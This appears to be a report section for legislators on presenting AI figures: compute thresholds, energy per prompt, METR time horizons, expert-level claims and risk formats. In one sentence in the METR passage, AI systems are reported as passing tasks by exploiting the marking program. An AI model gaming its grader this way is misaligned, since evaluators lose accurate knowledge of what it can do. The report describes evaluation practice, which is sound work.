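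In the third method, a language model only scored how close in meaning each reference was to the news sentence. A statistical model weighed that score along with the reference's familiarity and type, and a template supplied the words. *Beyond Numbers* (2024) describes a system that goes further. It uses generative AI to create the comparisons, moves between kinds of measurement and adds illustrations. A model that writes freely can get the size of the reference wrong, and a database with checked entries makes that error less likely.

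In the main test, 62 people acted as editors. Each saw 17 quotations from the New York Times and could add one of three comparisons or none. They chose the per-person figure 24% of the time, the workers' object 17% and the contextual comparison 24%, and added nothing 35% of the time. They were more likely to choose the per-person figure for larger sums. The test measured what people would choose for others to read, so it can't show which sentence readers would understand best.

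All such tools risk comparing amounts that cover different periods, as one of the quotations shows. It included an estimate that cutting off certain health subsidies would raise federal deficits by $194 billion "in the coming decade". One suggested comparison, "about 4% of the United States Federal budget in 2020", sets ten years of extra borrowing against one year of spending. Spread over the decade, the borrowing is about 0.4% of that budget each year. The per-person option, about $600, has a milder form of the same problem, since it amounts to $60 a year. The third option, twice the net worth of Bill Gates, avoids the problem because net worth isn't a yearly amount.

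People choosing a comparison may not check whether it is correct. In a follow-up, Cao and colleagues asked participants to explain their choices. About a quarter of the answers mentioned relevance to the text, another quarter mentioned familiarity, and 3% raised doubts about whether a comparison was correct. Before using a suggested comparison in a briefing, an official would need to check the reference's period, population and date, because the software may have matched only the topic.

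A trainer can teach people a set of reference quantities once, instead of attaching a comparison to every figure. In *Designing and Assessing Numeracy Training for Journalists*, Ranney, Rinne and colleagues (2008) gave 55 journalism students a list of 40 important quantities, such as populations and government budgets, and had them practise estimation. Compared with students who had not yet taken the course, the first group to take it cut their estimation errors by 36%, or by 20% once the researchers removed the most extreme answers. The course took 4.5 hours in class and 20 hours of homework, which few legislators would agree to. A one-page list of AI reference figures, with the size of a few known models and budgets, would take less of their time, but it would leave out the practice that may have produced the gain.

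### Training compute in law

Two laws define the most powerful AI models partly by how many arithmetic operations were used to train them, but few people have any sense of how large the thresholds are. Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", which brings extra duties to assess and reduce risk. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

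The obvious way to convey the EU and California compute thresholds is to imagine doing the operations by hand, one per second. A year has about 3.16 × 10^7 seconds, so the EU's 10^25 operations would take about 3.2 × 10^17 years, and California's 10^26 would take about 3.2 × 10^18. The universe is roughly 1.4 × 10^10 years old, so these are about 23 million and 230 million times its age.

A legislator comparing the laws mainly needs to know that California's threshold is ten times the EU's. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, for example, is above the EU's threshold and below California's. The comparison with the age of the universe obscures this difference, because 23 million and 230 million times the age of the universe both seem unimaginably large. It fails two of the requirements for a good reference, closeness and a simple multiplier. The bare exponents are no better for readers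 who don't use them, since 25 and 26 look almost equal.

| Comparison | EU, 10^25 operations | California, 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| One person, one operation a second | 3.2 × 10^17 years | 3.2 × 10^18 years |
| Eight billion people, one operation a second each | 40 million years | 400 million years |
| 10,000 chips, each sustaining 10^15 operations a second | 12 days | 116 days |
| Multiples of GPT-4's estimated training compute | about half | about five times |

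The last two rows show the tenfold difference in terms people can picture. Twelve days and nearly four months are familiar lengths of time, and they roughly match how developers work, running many chips for weeks or months. These times depend on the number and speed of the chips, so a writer has to hold both constant across the two thresholds. The other row uses GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023 and many legislators will have used through ChatGPT. OpenAI never published its training compute, so the table uses an estimate of 2 × 10^25 from the research organisation Epoch AI. If the estimate is wrong, both multiples are wrong by the same factor, and the gap between them is still tenfold.

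A plain sentence might work better than any of the rows: "California's threshold is ten times the EU's, and GPT-4 probably falls between them." It gives the ratio and uses a familiar model to show which law would apply based on compute alone. It still doesn't show how dangerous a model is, because operations measure the amount of computation used in training, and a smaller model trained by better methods can outperform a larger one.

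### Energy and water per prompt

The training thresholds are so large that most familiar comparisons don't show the difference between them. Almost any household comparison makes the electricity used for a single AI answer look negligible, because the amount is so small.

In August 2025 Google estimated that the median text prompt to its Gemini assistant, the middle one when prompts are ordered by energy use, took 0.24 watt-hours of electricity and 0.26 millilitres of water. Google restated these as less than nine seconds of watching television and about five drops of water. The conversions are sound, since a 100-watt television uses 0.24 watt-hours in 8.6 seconds and a drop is about a twentieth of a millilitre.

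Two months earlier, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had written that an average ChatGPT query uses about 0.34 watt-hours, which he compared to running an oven for a little over a second or an efficient lightbulb for a couple of minutes. Both comparisons describe the same amount of energy, but the lightbulb can make it seem larger because it runs for longer. A critic could accurately use the lightbulb comparison, and a defender could just as accurately use the oven.

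Changing the unit alone can change how people perceive a quantity. Zimmerman, Spiller, Reinholtz and Maglio ran six online experiments with over 1,600 participants on how people judge uncertainty. According to UCLA Anderson Review's summary, they found that bigger numbers feel riskier and that people adjust too little for the size of the unit. They did not test energy, but if the same habit applies there, 240 milliwatt-hours would feel like more than 0.24 watt-hours.

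The dispute over Google's estimate was mainly about what it counted. Google included idle backup machines, ordinary processors and cooling as well as the AI chips, and said that counting only the active chips would have given 0.10 watt-hours. That would have equalled less than four seconds of television instead of nine. But the estimate left out training the model, and its water figure covered only the data centres. Shaolei Ren of the University of California, Riverside, and the researcher Alex de Vries-Gao objected in The Verge that power stations also consume water to generate the electricity. If they consume three litres per kilowatt-hour, the prompt's 0.24 watt-hours would add 0.72 millilitres, raising the water figure from five drops to nearly twenty.

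They also criticised the carbon figure, which gave Google credit for the clean energy it buys rather than reflecting the local grid. These choices change the quantity itself, before anyone picks a familiar unit, but readers can't see them in a comparison like "five drops", which sounds like a direct measurement.

The estimate also goes out of date quickly. Google said that energy per median prompt had fallen 33-fold in a year. If so, the median prompt a year earlier used about 7.9 watt-hours, equivalent to nearly five minutes of television. A legislator who reads the nine-second comparison in a later briefing needs to know the estimate's date, and can't assume that the figure has kept falling, since newer systems may do more work for each prompt.

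A per-prompt figure can't show total use without the number of prompts, which Google did not publish. Suppose people sent one billion prompts a day at 0.24 watt-hours each. The total would be 240 megawatt-hours a day, and a writer could describe it in any of these ways:

| Familiar reference | The same electricity use |
|---|---|
| One prompt on a 100-watt television | under 9 seconds |
| One day's prompts on the same television | about 270 years |
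| Homes using 10,500 kilowatt-hours a year | about 8,300 homes |
| A power station producing one gigawatt | 1% of its output |
| US electricity use of 4,000 terawatt-hours a year | about 0.002% |

By Google's count of five drops of water per prompt, a billion prompts a day would use 260,000 litres, enough to fill an Olympic swimming pool about every ten days. This figure could also be presented as five drops per prompt to reassure an audience, or as 38 pools a year to alarm it.

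The total also has to be calculated from the mean rather than the median. Google chose the median so that a few very demanding prompts wouldn't distort the picture of a typical one, which is reasonable, but those prompts still add to the total electricity used. If 90% of prompts used 0.24 watt-hours each and 10% used 10, the median would still be 0.24 while the mean would be about 1.2, and every total in the table would be about a fifth of the correct figure.

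The fair comparison depends on the decision. Comparing the energy used by a chatbot query to nine seconds of television is useful for someone wondering whether to feel guilty about asking a question. A legislator is more likely to be deciding whether a region can supply a new data centre, so she needs to compare the site's demand in megawatts with the local grid's spare capacity, and its yearly water use with what the local supply can provide in a dry summer.

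## Human time and human expertise as measures of AI capability

Every legislator knows what an hour of work is, while few have a feel for a gigawatt. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI systems, uses hours of work in its best-known measure, the time horizon, which it introduced in March 2025. AISI later applied the same method to its cyber tasks. AI researchers and Wall Street investors now study METR's chart of time horizons closely, according to *How do you measure an AI boom?*, a New York Times article republished by the Malaysian newspaper The Star. Other measures compare AI systems with people at a particular career stage, as when a company claims that its system answers questions at "PhD level".

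### From timed tasks to a time horizon

METR has about 230 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They take a person anywhere from about a second to more than 20 hours. Each task is self-contained, and a program can check whether the result is correct.

METR pays skilled professionals, who have about five years of relevant experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the length of a task as the geometric mean of their times, counting only successful attempts. If one person took one hour and another took four, the geometric mean is the square root of 1 × 4, or two hours, while the ordinary average would be two and a half. If METR has no successful time for a task, a researcher estimates its length.

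METR then runs the AI system on each task, usually six to eight times, and marks each run as a pass or a fail. Staff look for runs that passed by exploiting the marking program and re-mark them.

The last step is to fit a curve to the results. METR uses a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to relate the success rate to the logarithm of the task's length. The formula that METR gives can be rewritten without logarithms:

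p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the predicted success rate on a task that takes a person time t. The fitting procedure finds the values of h and β that make the system's actual passes and fails most likely. When t equals h, p is one half whatever β is, so h is the 50% time horizon. The other number, β, sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Turning the formula round gives the horizon at any success rate p:

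horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For 80%, the part in the first bracket is 1/4.

### A worked example

On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with horizons of about 16 hours at 50% success and 3 hours 6 minutes at 80%. These two values determine the whole curve. Since 3.1 = 16 × (1/4)^(1/β), β is ln 4 divided by ln(16/3.1), or about 0.845.

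The odds of success on a task of length t are (h/t)^β, where h is the task length at which the system succeeds half the time. With h = 16 hours and β = 0.845, the odds on a one-hour task are 16^0.845, or about 10.4 to 1. That is a success rate of 91%, so the system would fail about 1 in 11 one-hour tasks.

The result depends on the 80% value. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts it at 4 hours, which would make β exactly 1 and reduce failures on hour-long tasks to one in seventeen.

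| Time a person needs | Predicted success, 80% horizon of 3 h 06 min | Predicted success, 80% horizon of 4 h |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 98% | 99% |
| 1 hour | 91% | 94% |
| 8 hours | 64% | 67% |
| 16 hours | 50% | 50% |

For a legislator, "fails about one hour-long task in eleven" may be more useful than "has a 16-hour horizon", because it includes the failure rate. But the choice of measure affects how large the same progress looks. If the horizon doubled to 32 hours and β stayed the same, success on hour-long tasks would rise by four percentage points, from 91% to 95%.

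When METR added Mythos Preview, it posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. None of the tasks is longer than 30 hours, so the results barely constrain the curve at long task lengths. METR (2026) had already tried to fix this in January by raising the number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called even the larger set "nearly saturated", meaning that the best systems failed few of its tasks.

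The 80% horizon is also less informative than it looks, because METR doesn't measure it separately from the 50% horizon. METR calculates both from one curve with only two adjustable numbers. If a system improves at very long tasks, the curve gets flatter, and the 80% horizon can fall even though the system got no worse at anything.

METR demonstrated a similar effect with Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model with a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. A researcher altered the data so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, which it hadn't quite done. This change lowered the 50% horizon to 9 hours and nearly doubled the 80% horizon, to over 2 hours. A logistic curve allows for almost no failures on very easy tasks, so a few careless mistakes there flatten the whole curve and lengthen the 50% horizon. The 91% for Mythos Preview comes from a curve of this kind, and the system's actual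 success rate on hour-long tasks could well differ by several percentage points.

### One model, several horizons

METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, an earlier model, was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The top of the interval is about 11 times the bottom, or three and a half doublings. METR found a long-run rate of one doubling every six to seven months, so the interval spans about two years of progress. One of the measure's main authors wrote in a note for METR that they had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 hours or 6.5 hours.

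METR calculates the interval by repeating the analysis on random selections from its tasks and the system's attempts at them. The interval therefore reflects chance variation in which tasks are in the collection, but not errors in the human times, which are large. METR estimates that 80% of individual times are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates are within a factor of four.

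Reasonable people could also analyse the same runs differently. METR tried many alternatives on Opus 4.6:

| Method | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| METR's standard method | 12 h |
| No task counted as longer than 8 hours | about 10 to 11 h |
| Correction for errors in the human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Only tasks that METR has not published | 7 h 11 min |
| Unpublished tasks, with the correction | 5 h 20 min |

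The correction for errors is very uncertain, and METR warns against relying on it too heavily. Still, a briefing could describe this model's horizon as a day and a half of work or as two-thirds of a day, with some support for either. A legislator can safely ignore a claim that one company's model has overtaken another's by 10% or 20%. METR writes in its note that it makes "little sense to care" about gaps that small.

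### What a horizon doesn't mean

People often take the time horizon to be how long an AI system can work by itself. The article in The Star describes the chart as showing how long AI agents "could work before getting stuck", and says they can complete the tasks "reliably", although the main chart uses a 50% success rate. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, a page that republishes the data, calls the value "the longest task that the model can complete", but describes the method correctly further down. No experiment appears to have tested how legislators read a time horizon, but there is little reason to expect them to do better than these careful writers.

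METR says the horizon measures how difficult tasks are, not how long the system works. When AI systems succeed, they are usually several times faster than people, so a system with a 16-hour horizon might need a few hours or less for a task that takes a person 16 hours.

The hours are also working hours, so sixteen of them make two working days, not two-thirds of a calendar day. METR counts a month as 167 hours, while a calendar month has about 730. Someone who confuses the two will misjudge when a trend reaches "a month" by about two doubling times.

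A 50% success rate on two-hour tasks could also mean either that a system always passes half of them and never passes the rest, or that it passes each one half the time. METR says the truth is in between. GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, always passed about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying therefore helps only on some tasks.

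Time horizons also do not add up across separate tasks. A system that solves a thousand one-hour maths problems has still done only one-hour tasks. METR reserves longer lengths for work that is hard to split among several people, such as fixing a complicated program in which each repair reveals a new fault.

An eight-hour time horizon doesn't mean AI can do any job with an eight-hour day, though some readers conclude that it does. METR gives three reasons against that conclusion. The human times come from people who were new to the problem, as a recent hire would be. The tasks are mostly about software. And most jobs involve other people and goals that a program can't score.

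The restriction to software matters because horizons differ widely between kinds of work. METR found similar horizons for mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require using a computer by looking at the screen. If the same gap applied to Opus 4.5, its software horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes would fall to about three to seven minutes. In its note, METR puts the horizon of another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. A minister therefore can't use the software figure to judge whether AI can process benefit claims.

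A horizon of X hours also doesn't mean that an employer can hand over every task shorter than X. Some tasks are worth automating only if the system succeeds at least 98% of the time, particularly where mistakes are damaging and hard to spot. Take the system that fails one hour-long task in eleven. If its failures look like its successes, someone has to check all eleven results to find the bad one, which could take more time than the system saved. METR adds that doubling the horizon doesn't double the amount of work AI can take over, because the remaining failures tend to be more complicated and take people longer to fix.

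### Whose hours?

Nathan Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, that the data on how long tasks take people are too poor to support any conclusion. In the version of the measure that METR published in 2025, 97 of the 170 tasks came from a set called HCAST, and METR used 286 successful human attempts at them, about three per task. METR recruited the people mainly through its employees' professional contacts.

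METR also paid participants $50 to $100 an hour, which gave them some reason to work slowly. It offered bonuses too, but one went only to the fastest person on each task, so most people could not count on it. Witkin's reasoning is plausible, but he doesn't measure how much the pay scheme slowed anyone down, and the instruction to work quickly would have had the opposite effect.

His better evidence comes from METR's own research. METR tested people on problems from its own software, and the staff who maintained that software solved them 5 to 18 times faster than the outsiders it had hired. If the same ratio applied to Mythos Preview's 16-hour figure, an insider would need between 53 minutes and 3 hours 12 minutes. METR accepts that its figures probably overstate the time an expert would need, and advises readers to interpret a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or freelance contractor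 two hours.

Whose hours to use depends on the decision. A firm choosing between an AI system and a freelancer needs to know how long the task takes an outsider. A legislator asking whether AI could replace experienced staff needs to know how long it takes an insider, and the published figure may be several times too high for that purpose.

Witkin also suspected that AI companies had trained their models on some of the tasks. He could identify 35 of the 46 groups of HCAST tasks that METR used, and 11 of those had solutions on the public internet. METR later recalculated its results using only unpublished tasks. Most models' 50% horizons changed by only 5% to 10%, in either direction. Opus 4.6 was the exception. Its horizon fell from 12 hours to just over 7, almost entirely because the recalculation excluded a few published machine-learning tasks. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained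 on them. METR suspects that the model is simply good at that type of problem, and that a handful of tasks can change the result substantially.

### The trend and its critics

METR's main defence is that the growth rate matters more than any single value. If every human time is too long by the same factor, every horizon is too long by that factor, but the doubling time stays the same and only the dates shift. If horizons are ten times too long, AI would reach any given level 3.3 doublings later than the chart suggests, or about 13 months later if the doubling time is four months.

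Witkin replies that the errors differ between tasks. Specialists might save little time on a one-minute task and a great deal on a ten-hour one. Correcting for that would reduce the estimated times most for long tasks, which would lengthen the doubling time.

He is right about the direction, but the effect may be small. Suppose one-minute tasks are timed correctly, and the overstatement grows steadily with task length until a task recorded as 16 hours really takes 4. (In minutes, the true length is then the recorded length to the power 0.8.) This fourfold error would change a doubling time from four months to five. The tasks cover such a wide range of lengths that even a large error at one end changes the slope of the trend line only slightly.

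*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a blog post by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), recalculated METR's results while allowing for uncertainty in the human times. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Individual horizons were far less stable. A systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people moved them by a factor of 2.3 up or down, and counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. The author says AI wrote nearly all the code, which is public. The analysis did not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people. If it did, the doubling time itself could be wrong.

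However, equal multiples on the chart may not represent equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely harder for the systems. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Telling a committee that AI "improved tenfold twice" would hide this difference.

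In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects to the 50% threshold. He was responding to alarm on social media after METR published the value for Mythos Preview, which some commentators said had "broken" the chart. He points out that the same tasks still leave plenty of room for improvement at 80% or 95% success. He regards reliability as the central weakness of current AI, and a chart based on only 50% success does not test it. He also doubts that the trend will last, comparing it to the growth of a baby that doubles its weight in four months but doesn't keep doubling it until college.

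METR agrees that the threshold is low, but says it can't measure a much higher one. To find a 99% horizon, it would need about 300 highly varied tasks at each length. The error rate in the tasks themselves would also have to be far below 1%, or a perfect system would appear to fail. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow at a similar pace, because the 50% and 80% trends have been very similar. But both values come from the same curve, which is defined by two numbers, so this similarity is weaker evidence than it seems.

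The more serious challenge is that the trend may be accurate for METR's tasks but a poor guide to ordinary work. Naam compares it with data that two companies released about their own staff's use of AI. By his account, AI could handle real tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI with 80% success. He had raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Estimates based on METR's chart were 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Some of the gap is expected because company staff know their own code, while the professionals METR hired were unfamiliar with the code they worked on, but Naam estimates that this accounts for a factor of ten at most.

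Naam also found that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations implied. This is a short period, and the longer horizons he used for comparison were projections from a general index of AI capability, not METR's measurements. Still, no adjustment to METR's human times would explain a difference in growth.

In November 2026, METR published a new round of results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update includes much longer tasks and some that call for judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities kept growing exponentially. But when METR asked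 models to design new tests of AI, its staff didn't consider any of them useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A time horizon based on tasks that a program can mark would not have shown either failure.

### Years of experience

The AI Security Institute defines the four grades of its cyber tasks in the glossary of its Trends Report:

| Grade | Experience in cybersecurity | Examples |
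|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | little or none | a data analyst or an engineer |
| Apprentice | 1 to 3 years | less skilled hackers for hire |
| Practitioner | 3 to 10 years | ransomware developers, security analysts |
| Expert | at least 10 years | veterans who know several areas of attack and defence |

The executive summary of the same report defines apprentice level as less than one year of experience. AISI's own documents are therefore inconsistent about the lowest professional grade, and the years also changed in the government's press release.

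Years of experience are a worse unit than hours in one important way. A ten-hour task is ten times as long as a one-hour task, but an expert with ten years of experience isn't ten times as skilled as someone with one. Nobody can calculate a doubling time from grades based on years of experience, or say whether the step from apprentice to practitioner is larger than the one from practitioner to expert.

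Applying these grades to AI also assumes that a system that can do expert work can do apprentice work too. This is nearly always true of people, who learn the apprentice work first, but AISI's results show that it isn't true of AI. In 2025 one model completed some expert tasks while the best models still failed half of their attempts at apprentice tasks. "Expert level" therefore describes only the hardest task that a system has managed.

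### "PhD-level" answers

AISI compared AI systems with human experts in chemistry and biology. It wrote more than 280 open-ended questions for each field, on subjects such as experiment design and laboratory techniques, and gave them to people with relevant PhDs or equivalent professional experience, which could include four or more years in biosecurity policy. The experts scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry.

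AISI reported that models first beat the biology experts in early 2024 and now exceed the expert baseline of 38% by up to 60%. The 60% must be relative to the baseline rather than a difference in percentage points, because AISI put the 2022 models 0.4 below the baseline, and 40 points below 38% would be a negative score. The best biology score was therefore about 61% (1.6 × 38%). Both "far surpassed PhD-level experts" and "got about four in ten answers wrong" describe this result. Neither phrase is quite fair by itself, since the first omits the wrong answers and the second omits that AISI made the questions hard on purpose and experts got more than six in ten wrong.

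The same report shows that a score on written questions can be a poor measure of ability in laboratory work. In another AISI test, models had to design a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that biologists use in genetic engineering. By 2025 models could find the DNA sequences they needed in online databases, but they still struggled to complete a design, for example because they joined the pieces in the wrong order. Models of that generation scored well above PhD holders on the written questions.

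AISI's results could also understate what AI can do. AISI often lacked the access needed to retrain a model for a task, and it didn't always build special software around the model or let the model use as much computing power as it could. A legislator therefore has to ask what the test covered rather than discount every "PhD-level" claim.

Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Claims About AI*, a brief for policymakers from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, offer a procedure for this. The reader first decides whether the claim is about something a test can measure directly, such as accuracy in arithmetic, or about something abstract, such as intelligence. She then writes down exactly what the claim is, and finally asks whether the evidence supports it. For the last step the brief lists five checks:

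- whether the test covers all the relevant cases
- whether its results agree with an established standard
- whether it measures the ability it is meant to measure
- whether the results hold in other settings
- what happens when people act on the results

The brief applies the procedure to GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. PhD experts answer about 65% of them correctly. According to Salaudeen and colleagues, a high score mostly supports the claim that a system can answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in those three subjects. The claim that it can answer specialist questions across science needs more evidence, such as results on open-ended questions and in other fields. They found little support for the claim that the system reasons like a graduate student, because GPQA contains no problems outside science and nobody has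 shown that GPQA scores match those on broader tests of reasoning.

Applying the procedure to AISI's cyber result shows that the evidence supports only the claim that "AI can now do some expert tasks in a controlled test", not the claim about an abstract ability that "AI has reached expert level in cybersecurity". A committee clerk could check most claims this way in an afternoon, if the company has published what it tested. However, the brief describes its scoring of GPQA as subjective and includes no trial of whether policymakers who use the procedure judge claims better than those who don't.

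### GPT-4 and the bar exam

The best-known comparison of an AI system with human professionals dates from March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4. The company said the model had passed a simulated bar exam, the test would-be lawyers take in most US states, with a score around the top 10% of test takers. Its predecessor, GPT-3.5, had scored around the bottom 10%. People could understand the claim without technical knowledge, and newspapers around the world repeated it.

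In a 2024 re-analysis in the journal *Artificial Intelligence and Law*, Eric Martínez, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, noted that the top-10% figure for GPT-4 on the bar exam seemed to be based on results from the February sitting. Many people who take the exam in February are retaking it after failing in July, and they score lower than test takers in general. Compared with a July sitting, GPT-4 beat fewer than 69% of test takers.

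The result kept falling as Martínez chose stronger comparison groups. He put GPT-4 at about the 62nd percentile among first-time test takers and about the 48th among those who passed. On the essays alone, arguably the part of the exam closest to a lawyer's daily work, it was at about the 15th percentile of those who passed. Martínez also questioned how OpenAI had marked the essays, but these differences don't depend on the marking, because they all use the score OpenAI reported and only the comparison group changes.

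The choice of comparison group would have mattered to a legislator in 2023. Someone worried about AI giving legal advice to the public would have wanted to compare GPT-4 with people who had qualified as lawyers, and by that standard it was about average overall and poor at essays. Even a true top-10% score would not have shown whether it could interview a client, find facts the client leaves out or notice that a case isn't worth bringing, because the bar exam gives test-takers the facts and the question.

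## Percentages, frequencies and ratios

An exam result is a rate, and a writer can state any rate in several ways without changing it. For example, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory trial from the summer of 2025 in which 77 novices had the internet and leading AI models, and 76 others had the internet alone. On one task, 53 people with AI succeeded, as did 42 without it.

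| Form | The same result |
|---|---|
| Percentage | 68.8% with AI, 55.3% without |
| Frequency | 69 in 100 with AI, 55 in 100 without |
| "1 in X", for failures | 1 in 3.2 failed with AI, 1 in 2.2 without |
| Total count | 11 more successes with AI |
| Ratio of success rates | 1.25 times as likely to succeed |
| Ratio of failure rates | 30% less likely to fail |
| Ratio of odds | 1.8 times the odds of success |
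| Absolute difference | 13.6 percentage points, or one extra success for every seven people |

Percentages and frequencies contain the same information, so a reader can convert one into the other. A ratio leaves out the starting rate, so "25% more likely" could describe a rise from 4% to 5% or from 55% to 69%, and the reader can't work out which from the ratio alone. A ratio can also sound more alarming than the difference between the two rates, so a writer could choose between them to alarm or calm a committee.

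### Big numerators and total counts

People often give too much weight to the top number of a fraction and too little to the bottom one, which psychologists call denominator neglect. *Frequency or total number?* (Jie, 2022) describes the classic demonstration, by Denes-Raj and Epstein in 1994. Participants could win money by drawing a red jelly bean from one of two bowls. The first bowl held 10 beans, one of them red, and the second held 100, nine of them red. Participants knew that the first bowl gave them a better chance (10% against 9%), but the second felt luckier.

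In 1997 Kimihiko Yamagishi found that the way a death rate is expressed can reverse people's judgement of which risk is greater. His participants rated cancer as riskier when they read that it kills 1,286 people out of 10,000 than when they read that it kills 24.14 out of 100, although the second rate is nearly twice as high.

The format affects professionals' judgments too. In experiments published in 2000, Paul Slovic, John Monahan and Donald MacGregor asked forensic psychologists and psychiatrists whether they would discharge a patient from a mental hospital. Of those told that 20 out of every 100 similar patients would commit an act of violence, 41% refused to discharge the patient, compared with 21% of those told that similar patients had a 20% chance of doing so. Follow-up work suggested that the percentage brought to mind one person who would probably harm nobody, while the frequency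 made people picture the violent patients. This is some of the more relevant evidence for legislators, because the participants were experts making a familiar kind of decision.

Jie tested several formats for presenting Covid-19 risk. In one experiment, 350 online workers imagined a business trip to a country of one billion people, where one person in 10,000 was infected, and rated the risk from 1 to 5. Ratings did not differ reliably between "1 in 10,000" (2.60), "10 in 100,000" (2.49) and "100 in 1,000,000" (2.41). Readers who saw the total, 100,000 infected people, rated the risk at 2.93. Leaving out the country's population raised that to 3.17, but the increase could have been due to chance, so people seem to have made little use of the population when they had it.

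These results only partly support Yamagishi's. In a second experiment with 622 people, ratings stayed flat as the top number rose from 1 to 1,000, then went up from 2.56 to 2.88 when it reached 10,000. That increase was significant at the usual threshold only on a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the expected direction.

Price and Matthews had also found no effect in 2009, using rates of 10% and 30% with denominators from 10 to 1,000. They thought denominator neglect disappears when people see both numbers side by side. That can't be the whole explanation, since Yamagishi's participants also saw both. A reviewer of Jie's paper suggested that people cancel matching zeros. This fits better, because people can easily reduce "10 in 100,000" to "1 in 10,000", but "1,286 out of 10,000" has no zeros to cancel.

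Decimals produced the least alarm. Participants who read that the infection rate was 0.0001 rated the risk at 1.70. In a later experiment by Jie, which used a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated the risk at 27 when given the decimal, 49 when given the total, and 30 to 32 when given both, in either order. Adding "1 in 10,000" to the total did not reduce perceived risk in this way.

The decimal may have calmed people partly because they didn't understand it. Of 94 participants who saw only the decimal, 72% chose the wrong total number of infections, usually one that was too low. In the earlier experiment, 54% of those who saw frequencies got the total wrong. Jie advises communicators to give totals if they want to raise perceived risk and decimals if they want to lower it, but warns that this could distort people's view of the facts. Every participant read about the same infection rate,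 so these experiments measure perceived size but can't show whether readers of any format would have noticed if infections had doubled.

A similar choice arises with safety filters, which block harmful requests to an AI system. If a filter fails on 1 harmful request in 10,000, its developer can call it 99.99% effective. If the system receives a billion prompts a day and 1 in 1,000 is harmful, the filter lets through 100 harmful requests a day. The filter can fail only on harmful requests, so a critic who multiplied the failure rate by all billion prompts would overstate the daily total as 100,000. A legislator needs the rate to compare two companies' filters and the total to judge how much harm gets past them.

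### One in X

Writers often state rare risks as "1 in X". According to Jie, Pighin and colleagues reported in 2011 that people see the same medical risk as higher when the numerator is 1, as in 1 in 200, than when it is larger, as in 5 in 1,000. Denominator neglect predicts the opposite. Perhaps "1 in 200" makes people think of themselves as the one.

The effect is real but modest. In a 2014 paper, Sirota and colleagues combined the available experiments and estimated the effect at 0.42 standard deviations, with an interval from 0.29 to 0.54. They called it a "smaller-than-you-think phenomenon" in the paper's title. Jie's own experiments showed at most a slight, non-significant effect.

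Risks written as "1 in X" are hard for legislators to compare because a larger X means a smaller risk. David Grimes and Gillian Snively tested this with 633 women at medical clinics in a study published in 1999. When two risks were given as 2.6 and 8.9 per 1,000, 73% of the women identified the larger one, but when the same risks were given as 1 in 384 and 1 in 112, only 56% did, barely better than guessing. A briefing that compares AI systems should therefore use the same denominator for all of them.

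### When frequencies help people reason

Frequencies are most useful when a problem combines several rates. Suppose a company monitors its AI system for misuse, and 1 request in 1,000 is malicious. The monitor flags 90% of malicious requests and, by mistake, 2% of innocent ones. In 100,000 requests, it would flag 90 malicious ones and 1,998 innocent ones, so about 4% of flagged requests are malicious. Many people who estimate this share from the original rates answer about 90%.

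Counting gives the right answer. Of 100,000 requests, 100 are malicious, and the monitor flags 90 of them. It also flags 1,998 of the 99,900 innocent requests. So 90 of the 2,088 flagged requests, or about 4%, are malicious. A legislator would want to know this percentage when deciding whether to make companies report every flagged user to the police.

Psychologists call counts like these natural frequencies. They help because each count already reflects how rare malicious requests are, so the reader only has to divide 90 by 2,088. In McDowell and Jacobs's 2017 meta-analysis of 20 years of experiments on natural frequencies, on average about 4% of people solved the problems when they saw percentages and about 24% when they saw natural frequencies. That is a large improvement, but about three-quarters of the people who saw natural frequencies still got the answer wrong.

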